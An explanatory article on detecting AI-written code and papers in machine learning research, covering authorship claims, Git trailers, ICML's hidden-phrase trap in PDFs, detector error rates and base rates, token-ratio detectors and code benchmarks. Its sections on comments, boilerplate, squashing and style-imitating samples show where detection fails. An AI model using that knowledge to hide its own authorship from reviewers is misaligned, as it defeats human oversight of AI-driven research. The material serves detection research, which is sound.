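# Forensic detection of AI-written code, experiment designs and papers in machine learning research

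## What has to be shown and how detectors are scored

Forensic detection of AI authorship means trying to establish, from a finished piece of work and the records around it, whether an AI system produced it. In machine learning research, the work may be training code, the design of an experiment, or the paper that reports the results. The AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and code and generate more of both. Work is *AI-generated* if a model produced it and nobody substantially rewrote it. It has *mixed authorship* if one file or text contains both human-written and model-written parts. A detector takes an item and returns a score or a verdict about its origin.

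Several groups want such verdicts. Conferences have rules to enforce. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejected 178 submissions to its position-paper track without review, 18.4% of the total, under a rule that limited AI to copy-editing and similar changes. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that another conference, ICML, rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had used a language model after agreeing not to. Employers may want to know whether candidates wrote their own answers to coding tests. Maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes enter a shared project, want to know what they are reviewing, and those of the Linux kernel ask contributors to label AI help (*AI Coding Assistants*). Anyone who would restrict AI-driven AI development also needs a way to tell how much of it is happening.

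### Four claims about authorship

A critic who says that AI wrote a research group's training script could mean that a model typed the code or that it edited code a person had written. The critic may also mean that one particular model or product did so, or that a model decided what the code should do, such as which experiment to run. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a researcher can settle every detail of an experiment and have a model type the code, or type every line of code for an experiment that a model proposed.

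Detectors are best at showing that a model typed a text, because the evidence is in the wording. It is harder to show that a model edited a text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the source of a text's content from the source of its wording. They took 1,800 human-written texts (news, stories and web pages) and had each of four small open models produce three more versions: a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own text. They then set each detector to flag 1% of the human originals. The two best detectors, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, both measure how predictable a text is to a language model. They caught 91.2% and 93.5% of the texts that the models had written directly, but only 30.8% and 15.1% of the human texts that a model had rewritten. When a model rewrote its own text, they still caught 78.3% and 83.0%, so rewriting by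 a model does not by itself make a text much harder to detect. Perrone and Romano attribute the gap partly to the human origin of the content and partly to how heavily the models changed the wording.

Whether those misses count as errors depends on the rule. The NeurIPS track allowed copy-editing, so a detector that doesn't flag polished human prose would suit it fairly well. Some ICML reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all, and the same detector would miss real violations by them. ICLR rejects papers that make extensive use of language models without disclosing it, so failing to disclose is part of the offence there.

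To show that a particular model did the work, an investigator needs something that distinguishes one model from another, or a label that names it. A project can decide to drop such labels. Until July 2026 the Linux kernel asked contributors to give the tool and model version on an "Assisted-by" line. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, replaced both with the word "LLM", arguing that the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and carried little useful information. A kernel commit that follows the new rule can support the claim that a model helped, but it can't be used to identify the model.

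The claim that a model made the decisions is the furthest from anything visible in the product. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit and every request to a model. They then labelled the same texts under seven definitions of "AI-generated", some taken from the literature and some their own. When a sentence counted as AI-generated if at least half its words came from a model, the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged 18% and 34% of the other sentences. When only those AI sentences that directly answered the prompt or contained a key idea or argument counted, the wrong flags rose to 50% and 56%, because the model-written sentences this definition permits still look model-written. The logs showed which sentences a model had written, but the researchers used another language model to judge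 each sentence's content and separate the permitted ones from the rest.

Schnell (2026) uses his own paper, *Who Wrote This?*, as an example. He posed the question and suggested the link to Turing's imitation game. GPT-5.6 Pro connected it to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and titles, and drafted some passages. Schnell rewrote most sections. Neither "human" nor "AI" fits that history, and the final wording does not preserve it. Schnell also separates four conclusions that people tend to confuse: the text resembles model output, a model produced it, this person used a model, and this person broke a rule. Each conclusion after the first needs evidence beyond what establishes the one before it.

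### Where the evidence comes from

Some evidence comes from the artifact itself, such as its word choice, layout, comment style, or how well a language model can predict each successive word. This is the only kind of evidence available when a text or file has no recorded history. It is indirect, because human work can have the same properties that a detector associates with models. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of them as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

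Other evidence is a mark that someone placed on purpose. A watermark, for example, is a statistical or structural signal in a model's output that allows the output to be recognised later. ICML instead put hidden instructions in each paper's PDF for any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. The great advantage of marks is that their error rate can be calculated from how they were chosen. ICML's organisers picked from 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 of wrongly flagging even a single review among all those under the no-AI rule. For properties of the artifact, researchers have to estimate the error rate from samples of human work. According to the organisers, a flagged review shows only that the reviewer used a model at some point while composing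 it.

Records made alongside the work are another source of evidence. They include drafts, version histories, logs of requests to a model, and cryptographically signed statements of origin. For 123 further submissions, NeurIPS told authors they could clear themselves with a version history that showed the paper before and after the use of AI. Records can provide evidence of who decided what, which wording alone cannot. But their reliability depends on the people and tools that keep them, and as Schnell notes, a valid signature does not establish that the history it covers is true or complete.

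### Commits, pull requests and trailers

For code, the records that outsiders can most often read are those of Git, the program in which most software projects store their history. A *commit* is one recorded set of changes, with an author and a message. Imagine that a developer, Dana Reyes, works with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs programs and submits changes with little human input. This one has the invented name CodeHelper. Their commit changes one line of a training script and carries this message:

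```
Lower the learning rate after warm-up

Two runs diverged near step 4,000.

Co-authored-by: CodeHelper <codehelper@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

The last two lines are *trailers*, which Git's documentation describes as structured lines, similar to e-mail headers, at the end of an otherwise free-form message. The co-author line follows the format in GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors*, which gives each co-author a line with a name and an e-mail address. In the Linux kernel, the "Signed-off-by" line has legal weight because the person who adds it certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel's rules forbid AI agents from adding it.

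Dana puts this commit together with three others in a *pull request*, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. A maintainer reads and accepts it. Many projects then "squash" the four commits, combining them into one new commit with a new message. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), squashing erases metadata that would otherwise reveal AI use. A commit may also never have had a trailer, since a person who accepts suggestions inside an editor and commits the result leaves none. A count of labelled commits therefore gives a lower bound on AI use, but only if the labels are genuine, and a trailer is ordinary text that anyone can type or copy.

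### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors give each item a score, which is higher for items that look more like a model's work, and flag every item that scores above a *threshold*. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of AI-written items that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of human-written items that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector flags less human-written work but misses more AI-written work.

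Better software can ease this trade but cannot abolish it. Schnell sets out the standard result for a collection that is half human and half AI-generated. The smallest average error that any detector can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if humans and models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. Anything in between leaves some error, because some texts could have come from either source. Rewriting that brings the two sources closer together raises this minimum for every detector at once.

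*AUC* (also written AUROC) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh text, found a public detector with an AUC of 0.292, so it usually ranked human passages above machine ones.

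A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. If 5% of human-written files score above every AI-written file and the other 95% score below all of them, the AUC is 0.95. Yet at any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of human files, the detector catches no AI-written files. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of model-written texts for testing detectors, also criticizes AUC for not accounting for *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are AI-written. Someone with a flagged file needs to know the precision to judge how likely the file is to be AI-written.

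### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of AI-written items in the collection under examination. Take N files, of which a share b is AI-written. A detector with true positive rate T flags TbN of the AI-written files. There are (1 − b)N human-written files, and with false positive rate F the detector also flags F(1 − b)N of those. Correct flags divided by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

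precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

Suppose a hypothetical detector with T = 50% and F = 6% examines 10,000 files with a base rate of 6%. It flags 300 of the 600 AI-written files and 564 of the 9,400 human-written files, so its precision is 300/864, or about 35%. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged files are human-written, even though the detector is more than eight times as likely to flag an AI-written file as a human-written one.

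The share of flagged items that are AI-written rises quickly as the false positive rate falls. In the table, T stays at 50% while F varies, with two other base rates for comparison.

| False positive rate | Human files flagged, of 9,400 | Precision at 6% base rate | Precision at 1% base rate | Precision at 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 564 | 35% | 8% | 89% |
| 1% | 94 | 76% | 34% | 98% |
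| 0.1% | about 9 | 97% | 83% | 99.8% |

At a 6% base rate, F has to fall to about 3.2% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.17% for 95% of them to be correct. Those figures assume that T stays at 50%, which requires a better detector. Raising the old detector's threshold would lower T as well. If T fell to 10% by the time F reached 1%, precision would be 39%, only slightly better than 35%.

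Of the 9,136 unflagged files in the original example, 300 (3.3%) are AI-written. Passing this detector therefore lowers a file's chance of being AI-written from 6% to 3.3%, which is weak evidence of human authorship. The flagged share, 8.6%, also overstates the AI-written share, 6%, so estimating that share requires a separate correction.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces cybersecurity's warning about base rates to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that software for spotting network intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. Schnell calculates the effect of base rates for student essays. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95% when half the essays are AI-generated, but about 16% when one in a hundred is. So a vendor who advertises a precision, or an "accuracy", measured on a half-and-half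 test set tells a buyer little about how the detector will perform on a collection where AI-written work is rare.

Many papers on code detection report *macro F1* instead. F1 combines precision P and true positive rate T into one number, 2PT / (P + T), and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for the AI class and the F1 for the human class. For the invented detector, macro F1 rises only from 0.68 at a 6% base rate to 0.71 on a half-and-half set, while precision rises from 35% to 89%. Plain F1 for the AI class can also be high for a detector that flags nearly everything. On whole documents, six of the eight open detectors tested by Dycke and colleagues scored 0.743, exactly what a program would score by calling every document AI-generated. Those six flagged between 98.6% and 100% of the documents that counted as human.

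### Fixed false positive rates and old human text

Because false positives matter so much, careful researchers fix the FPR first and then report the TPR. They run the detector on a set of human-written items, set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed, and count how many AI-written items score above it. The result is usually called "TPR at 1% FPR". It allows a fair comparison between detectors, which their default settings do not. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large benchmark for text detectors, in which every detector uses the same nominal threshold of 0.5. At that setting, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts and Binoculars flagged none.

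A detector's FPR depends on the population it is measured on, so fixing the rate on one set of human work does not guarantee it on another. In the Kazakh study, detectors with thresholds set for a 1% FPR flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human passages, though they missed much of the machine text. Two detectors that the researchers trained on Kazakh and left at the default threshold flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages. The essays by non-native speakers are a more severe example. Researchers call this kind of difference between the data used to develop a detector and the data it judges *distribution shift*.

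All of this requires items that are certain to be human-written. That is hard to establish for recent work, so researchers usually use work that predates the tools. NeurIPS checked Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on the social effects of computing that took place before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram gave none of them a score of 50% or more. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled these "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use and accepted its less confident verdicts. For code, *From Tokens to Files* (2026) measured false positives on 19,445 repository files from before 2022.

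Checking a very low claimed FPR takes a large control. Zero flags among 159 papers is reassuring, but a detector with a true FPR of 1.9% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. NeurIPS also relied on other audits of Pangram, which put the rate below 0.1%. With 19,445 files, an FPR of 0.1% would produce about 19 false flags, enough to measure.

As a control, old work can only measure the false positive rate, because none of it is AI-written. It may also differ from what people write now. Programmers have moved to new libraries, and some have probably picked up habits of phrasing and layout from the models they use, so a threshold that rarely flags code from 2021 may flag more of the code that people write by hand in 2026. Old code could also be flagged more often than new handwritten code, because public code from before 2022 is likely to be in the models' training data, and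 a detector that relies on predictability may mistake it for AI output.

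## Classifiers that read the code

A classifier that reads code works from the file alone, without commit history or labels. Some of these classifiers measure how predictable the code is to a language model. Others learn from examples that researchers have marked as human-written or AI-written. A newer design compares two versions of the same language model, one tuned on each kind of code. Accuracy varies a good deal between designs, and even more with the choice of test data.

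### Predictability scores

A language model reads code as a sequence of *tokens*, each a word, part of a word or a symbol, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A detector can run a model over a finished file and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually appears. Models write by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, while people have habits, abbreviations and changes of mind that a model doesn't predict. These detectors therefore rely on the assumption that AI-written code is more predictable than human code, even to a model that didn't write it. Researchers call them "zero-shot" because they need no labelled examples except to set a threshold.

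The simplest score is *log-rank*. At each position, the model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the detector takes the natural logarithm of the actual token's rank. The model's first choice scores 0 and its hundredth about 4.6. A low average over the file suggests AI authorship.

One weakness of log-rank is that some code is hard to predict whoever writes it. Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this by comparing the file with what the model would have chosen in the same places:

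score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in file x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that this sum would have if the model had picked each token. A high score means that the file matches the model's predictions unusually closely. Binoculars uses two models and divides how unpredictable the file is for one of them by how unpredictable one model's predictions on that file are for the other. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. DetectCodeGPT, which is designed for code, inserts extra spaces and line breaks into copies of a file and measures how much less predictable the copies are. This works because models lay out code more regularly than people do.

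These scores do badly on recent code. *From Tokens to Files* tested six of them on files written entirely by current models. At thresholds that flagged 1% of human files, no score caught more than 1% of the AI-written ones, which is no better than flagging files at random. AUCs ranged from 0.365 to 0.486, so the human files usually looked more predictable than the AI-written ones. The models had mostly worked from a written specification and had never seen the human version, so its wording could not influence theirs. Some of the human files may also have been in a scoring model's training data.

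### Encoders trained on labelled code

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. CodeBERT and UniXcoder are encoders trained on large collections of code, and ModernBERT is one trained on a mixture of code and ordinary language. To build a detector, researchers add a small output layer that converts the numbers into a probability for each class. They then *fine-tune* the network, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on labelled files. An encoder can process only a limited length of text at once, often 512 tokens, so developers either cut long files short or score them in pieces and average the results.

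The network learns which features to use from the training files. It may learn a habit of the models, such as a style of comment or a way of naming variables. It may equally learn an accidental difference in how the researchers collected the two sets of files, which distinguishes the sets just as well in their own test data.

### A ratio between two tuned models

The detector in *From Tokens to Files* keeps the token-by-token reading of the predictability scores but adds training. It starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model for code, and leaves that model's weights unchanged. The researchers trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify the model's predictions. One adapter learned to predict AI-written files and the other learned to predict human-written files. For the token x_t at position t, given everything before it, the score is

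s_t = log p_ai(x_t) − log p_hum(x_t)

and the file's score is the average of s_t over all its tokens. Suppose the AI-side model gives a word in a comment a probability of 0.6 and the human-side model gives it 0.4. The score for that word is log 1.5, or about 0.41, which counts towards AI authorship. A closing bracket that both models expect with probability 0.98 scores 0. It is very predictable, but it is no evidence either way.

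The subtraction greatly improves detection. The AI-side model's predictions alone gave an average AUC of 0.522, close to guessing. Comparing the AI-side model with the unmodified one raised it to 0.773, and comparing it with the human-side model raised it to 0.838. The human-side comparison had an AUC of only 0.506 by itself, but it helps because it removes the part of the score that reflects how predictable the code is in general.

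Each token provides very little evidence, so a verdict on a file depends on many small differences adding up. The researchers' threshold for a 1% FPR was an average of 0.0116, which means that the AI-side model had to assign the tokens probabilities only about 1.2% higher, on geometric average, than the human-side model did.

The researchers also trained two small networks on these token scores to find AI-written parts within a file. One gives a probability for each block of 8 or 16 lines, and the other for each line. Averaging the block or line probabilities gives another score for the whole file.

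### How much AI-written code they catch

For training data, the researchers took files from public repositories and had GPT-5.6 summarise each one as a specification. One of four models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 or GLM-5.2) then wrote a new file from the specification alone, because a model that saw the original would rewrite it, and the detector might learn to recognise rewriting instead of AI authorship. The two adapters trained on 12,002 files, half of them human-written. The block and line networks trained on 1,582 files of mixed authorship and their human originals. The test set had 2,541 human files and 11,773 files that were wholly or partly AI-written, and no repository supplied files for both training and testing.

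The AI-written test files were produced in six ways. The table shows the TPR of several detectors on each kind, with every threshold set to flag exactly 1% of the human test files. UniXcoder and the ModernBERT-based DroidDetect were trained on the same files as the token ratio.

| How models produced the code | Fast-DetectGPT | UniXcoder | DroidDetect | Token ratio | 8-line blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
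| Whole file from a specification, same four models | 0.2% | 53.1% | 67.6% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Whole file from a specification, four other models | 0.2% | 43.0% | 64.0% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Whole file, after seeing the human one | 0.2% | 46.4% | 57.2% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Refactoring inside a human file | 0.4% | 16.1% | 20.2% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| Completing a human file | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
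| Filling gaps in a human file | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The token ratio beats the encoders in every row. To test whether this was only because it uses a bigger or better model, the researchers added an ordinary classification layer to the same Qwen model and trained it on the same files. This classifier's average TPR over the six kinds was 30.5%, against 47.1% for the ratio.

The token ratio detected as many files from four models that were not in its training data (Qwen3-Coder-Plus, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7) as from the four that were. This suggests that detectors may keep working when new models are released, though all eight models worked from the same kind of specification.

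### Files with mixed authorship

Detection rates differ much more between the top and bottom halves of the table than between models. The token ratio detects about four in five files that a model wrote from a specification, but only 12% of the human files that a model completed and under 6% of those in which it filled gaps. At that last rate, it flags gap-filled files less than six times as often as purely human ones.

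Part of the problem is that human code dilutes the score. If a model wrote 20 lines of a 200-line file, the other 180 pull the average towards zero. Each AI-written line is also weaker evidence, because a model that continues someone's file tends to adopt the names and layout it finds there. To estimate how much each effect matters, the researchers scored only the lines they knew the models had written and compared them with the same lines in the human original. This raised the AUC from 0.775 to 0.888 in files whose AI-written stretches were typically at least 25 lines long, but only from 0.510 to 0.560 where the stretches were typically four lines or fewer. Even a detector given the exact location of short insertions would therefore do little better than guessing.

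The block scores recover some of what averaging loses, mainly when most of the file is AI-written. The token ratio and the 8-line blocks each caught about 11% of files in which a model wrote less than a fifth of the lines. When a model wrote at least four-fifths of the lines, the blocks caught 48% of files and the ratio caught 27%.

A test on outside data gave similar results. HybridCodeAuthorship contains files that people and models wrote together, with a label for every line and AI-written stretches that are typically two lines long. Without further training, the line network reached a line-level F1 of 62.5, above the best result of 56 in the HybridCodeAuthorship paper. But a detector can get a high F1 by flagging many lines, and the network's AUC for single lines was only 0.589. It was better at identifying files that contained AI-written lines, with an AUC of 0.786, though it caught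 only 19.1% of those files at a 1% FPR.

### False alarms on older code

The 19,445 repository files from before 2022 were a good check on the false positive rate. The researchers set the thresholds on other data, aiming for a 1% rate, and the four scoring methods wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of these files. The rate therefore stayed below the target when the researchers moved from the study's own human files to ordinary repositories.

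The scores for parts of files are much less reliable. On the same old code, the detector wrongly flagged 17.3% of single lines, 9.9% of 8-line blocks and 8.9% of 16-line blocks. The files average about 100 lines, so a typical human-written file would have around 17 lines marked as AI-written. Some of these false alarms come from looser settings, since the researchers chose the line threshold to maximise F1 rather than to hold false alarms at 1%. A tool that highlights lines for a reviewer would need a much stricter threshold, and would then miss more of the AI-written lines.

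The false alarm rate also varies by language. The token ratio flagged 0.16% of human files in Go, 0.28% in Java and 0.33% in Python, but 1.23% in Ruby, 1.42% in PHP and 1.88% in Objective-C. The 16-line blocks flagged 4.3% of Dart files. Some of these samples are small (4.3% of the 255 Dart files is 11 files), but using one threshold for all languages clearly produces more false alarms for some programmers than for others. Python, the main language of machine learning research, has one of the lower rates, at 0.13% to 0.39% depending on the score.

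### How much of the signal is in comments

Comments, which programmers write for each other and the computer ignores, carry a large part of the evidence. When the researchers removed comments from the files, the token ratio's TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Comments alone gave 22.9%, and code tokens alone gave 6.4%. The AUC fell much less, from 0.837 with everything to 0.744 with only code tokens, so reporting only the AUC would largely hide the loss.

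That makes the detector sensitive to ordinary differences in style. Some teams write few comments, and some tools strip them before publication. In either case, a detector set to a low false positive rate would lose most of its power, even if no one was trying to evade it. Spacing and indentation matter less. Erasing nearly all the formatting lowered the average AUC by only 0.035.

### From 99% to worse than a coin toss

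*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) presents DroidCollection, a set of more than a million code samples in seven programming languages, with AI-written code from 43 models. It covers general software from GitHub, solutions to programming puzzles, and research and data-science code. The samples include human code, AI-written code, human code that a model completed or rewrote, and "adversarial" code in which a model imitates human style. The researchers trained the original DroidDetect detectors on this collection. When the task was only to separate human from AI-written code, the larger version had a weighted F1 score of 99.4 out of 100 on general software and 98.4 on puzzle solutions. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with larger classes given more weight.

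The researchers then trained the smaller version on one kind of code at a time.

| Trained on | General software | Puzzle solutions | Research and data science |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Puzzle solutions | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research and data science | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

A detector that was nearly perfect on puzzle solutions was almost useless on general software, and vice versa. Changing the programming language reduced performance less. A version trained only on Python averaged 86.8 across six language groups, though versions trained on other languages scored only 69 to 76 on Python.

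*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well detectors handle unfamiliar programming languages and kinds of code. The benchmark extends DroidCollection to two million samples, 77 models and nine languages. In its first task, detectors trained on puzzle solutions in Python, Java and C++ were tested on other languages and other kinds of code. The best fine-tuned encoder had a macro F1 of 34.1, below the 45.7 expected from random guessing. Averaged over the detectors, macro F1 was 63 when both the language and the kind of code were familiar, and 42 when only the language was new. It fell to 20 when only the kind of code was new, about as low as when both were new.

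The low scores mostly come from human code being labeled AI-written. All six classifiers that used counts of syntactic features, such as loops and function definitions, scored exactly 18.02. A program that labeled every sample AI-written would get that score if 22% of the samples were AI-written. *From Tokens to Files* drew 20,000 samples from this task, and about that share were AI-written. Orel and colleagues also looked for samples that every detector got wrong, and all of these were human code labeled AI-written.

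A narrower task in the benchmark is to identify which family of models, such as Gemini or Llama, wrote a sample, or whether a human did. The best detector, based on ModernBERT, reached a macro F1 of only 32.8 over the 12 options. It recognised 99.6% of human samples and 80.7% of OpenAI's, but it labelled nearly half of StarCoder's samples as human. StarCoder was trained mainly on public code written by humans. These results are weak support for identifying which company's model wrote a piece of code from the code alone.

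Another task separates human, AI-written, hybrid and adversarial code. The ModernBERT detector was also best at this task, with a macro F1 of 61.7. It labelled 58.1% of the hybrid samples as fully AI-written and only 39.1% as hybrid. The errors were concentrated among human programs that a Llama model had rewritten. A project that permits AI editing but bans fully AI-written code couldn't enforce that rule with such a detector.

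### The SemEval competition

SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, included code detection as Task 13 in 2026. Orel was among the organisers, and the data came largely from the same sources. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the training set for Subtask A had 500,000 puzzle solutions, about 457,000 of them in Python. The test added five languages, as well as research and production code.

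| Subtask | Score of a leading system (macro F1) | Place | CodeBERT baseline | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: human or AI-written | 0.737 | 6th of 81 | 0.305 | 0.500 |
| B: which of ten model families, or human | 0.422 | 7th of 34 | 0.229 | 0.091 |
| C: human, AI-written, hybrid or adversarial | 0.686 | 5th of 32 | 0.481 | 0.250 |

Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report the scores for Subtasks A and B. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report the score for Subtask C and the baselines, and take their systems' placements from an unofficial ranking. The winning scores were higher, and Skurla and colleagues call the gap between their systems and the best ones significant. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report 0.845 on the test set for Subtask A, down from 0.993 on familiar validation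 data. Their first classifier for Subtask B was 88.4% accurate but had a macro F1 of 0.086, because 88.4% of the samples were human-written and it failed on the rarer classes.

Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, reported a steeper drop. Their fine-tuned CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.9935 on the training data but 0.3532 on new languages and kinds of code. It still caught 87.9% of the AI-written samples, but only 22.1% of the samples it flagged were AI-written. If AI-written code made up 22% of their test data, as in AICD Bench, the classifier must also have flagged about 87% of the human samples, and a flagged sample was about as likely to be AI-written as one picked at random.

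### Why good scores don't transfer

One reason is that the detectors learn cues that hold for only one kind of code. Orel and colleagues examined the detectors in *AICD Bench* with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a classifier's verdict. The detectors relied heavily on the standard openings of puzzle solutions, and words that explain or demonstrate something often led them to label human-written code as AI-written. People solving timed puzzles rarely explain their code, so an explanation in a puzzle solution is a reasonable sign that a model wrote it. Research code is often full of explanatory comments, so the same cue produces false positives there.

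Another reason is that all the scores may rise or fall together on unfamiliar code, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place. The system that Skurla and colleagues entered in Subtask A scored 0.480 when it flagged every sample with an estimated AI probability above 0.5, and 0.698 when it flagged only samples with a probability of 1.0. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) raised their macro F1 from 0.47 to 0.56 by changing only the threshold. In both systems, the AI-written samples still tended to score higher than the human ones. An investigator can correct the threshold in the same way using comparable code known to be human-written, such as a research group's own files from before 2022, if those exist.

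A better threshold can't repair a detector that ranks the samples badly, though. *From Tokens to Files* tested detectors trained on its own data on DroidCollection, with thresholds that flagged exactly 1% of the human samples there. The best detector caught 14.5% of the samples in which a model had been involved. After training on DroidCollection's training data, it caught 94.0%. The threshold can't explain the difference, and the earlier test with four new models suggests that new models alone don't explain it either. The paper concludes that most of what its detectors learn from these benchmarks is specific to how each benchmark's makers generated the samples. A score of 95% or more therefore shows that a detector has learned one collection, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a codebase from somewhere else.

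### What adversarial training repairs

Many detectors fail when a model imitates human style. The adversarial samples in DroidCollection came from models prompted or tuned to write more like people. GPTZero caught 10% of them and Fast-DetectGPT caught 48%. The text detector M4 caught 73%, but only because it flagged so much, including 60% of the human samples.

Fine-tuning on DroidCollection cut M4's false positive rate from 60% to 9%, and the fine-tuned model caught 67% of the adversarial samples. DroidDetect, which was explicitly trained on such samples, caught 92%. Its larger version wrongly flagged 2% of human samples and its smaller version 7%. These results are good evidence for Orel and colleagues' claim that a modest amount of adversarial training data fixes the weakness they found. But the test samples came from the same two methods as the training samples, so we don't know how well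 DroidDetect would detect a kind of imitation it wasn't trained on.

Adversarial training also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar code. In *AICD Bench*, half of the test samples came from sources outside the training data. The ModernBERT detector, which was also trained on adversarial samples, labelled only 7.3% of the adversarial test samples as human, but it misclassified 23.3% of the human samples, mostly as "hybrid".

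### Research code and training scripts

None of these studies reports separate results for model-training scripts or notebooks. The nearest category is DroidCollection's research and data-science code, which includes repositories that accompany papers and was the hardest of the three categories to classify. The larger DroidDetect scored 93.2 on this code, against 99.4 on general software. Its score on research code was 80.4 when it also had to recognise code that a model had completed or rewritten. GPTZero scored 44.7. The smaller DroidDetect scored only 72.6 on research code even when it was trained on nothing else.

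Training scripts may be harder still, because so much of a typical script is boilerplate that imports the usual libraries, reads settings, loads the data and runs a loop to compute the loss and gradients and update the weights. The libraries largely determine how those lines are written, so a person and a model will often write nearly the same thing. No detector can separate two authors on text that both would have produced. In the data for *From Tokens to Files*, some human files and their AI-written counterparts were identical byte for byte.

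With a token ratio, boilerplate mostly leads to missed files. In a hypothetical script, for example, 30% of the tokens are distinctive and average 0.03, while the rest score 0. The file averages 0.009, below the threshold of 0.0116, even though the distinctive part alone is well above it. With predictability scores, boilerplate leads to false alarms because it is highly predictable. On HybridCodeAuthorship, log-rank had an AUC of 0.007, which means it ranked almost every purely human file as more machine-like than the files with AI-written lines. The researchers attributed this to boilerplate-heavy human files. An encoder might make either error, depending on which libraries were common in the AI-written half of its training data.

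A detector has to rely on the parts of a script where the author had a choice, such as variable names, comments, log messages and the structure of the experiment. Comments probably matter even more here than in the files that the researchers tested. Many research groups also start from an existing codebase, where a model edits or extends files that people wrote. The lower half of the table is the relevant part for that kind of work. The token ratio caught only 6% to 31% there, on data that the researchers regard as easier than real use.

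## Identifying coding agents from commits

A commit contains more evidence than a file because it includes a message describing the change and a list of the files changed, as well as the code itself. Researchers have used all three to look for coding agents, with methods first developed to identify human programmers.

### Stylometry of human programmers

*Stylometry* infers authorship from measurable habits in code or prose. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, tested it on C++ solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which all entrants work on the same problems. Layout features recorded details such as tabs, spaces and empty lines, and vocabulary features counted keywords, names and other words. Syntax features came from the *abstract syntax tree*, which represents a program as nested constructs, such as a function containing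 an if-statement that contains a comparison and a return. Changing the spacing or comments does not change the tree. According to *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of the field, syntax features reflect how a programmer tends to build loops and logical expressions.

The researchers trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the author, on eight files from each of 250 programmers. It correctly identified the author of a ninth file 95% of the time, although all 250 had solved the same nine problems. With 1,600 programmers and a mixture of problems, accuracy was 93%. Syntax carried most of the information. In a test with 62 programmers, syntax features alone gave 96% accuracy, while layout and vocabulary without syntax gave 89%. An early version for Python, which used only syntax, identified the author of only 54% of files from 229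 programmers.

In all these tests, the true author was one of the candidates. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier to separate one suspect from a mixed group of other people, it correctly identified all of the suspect's files. But it also attributed to the suspect about 18% of the files by an outsider whose work was not in the training data. Rejecting attributions that receive few votes can help. In another test, requiring at least 15% of the votes excluded all 420 files by outsiders.

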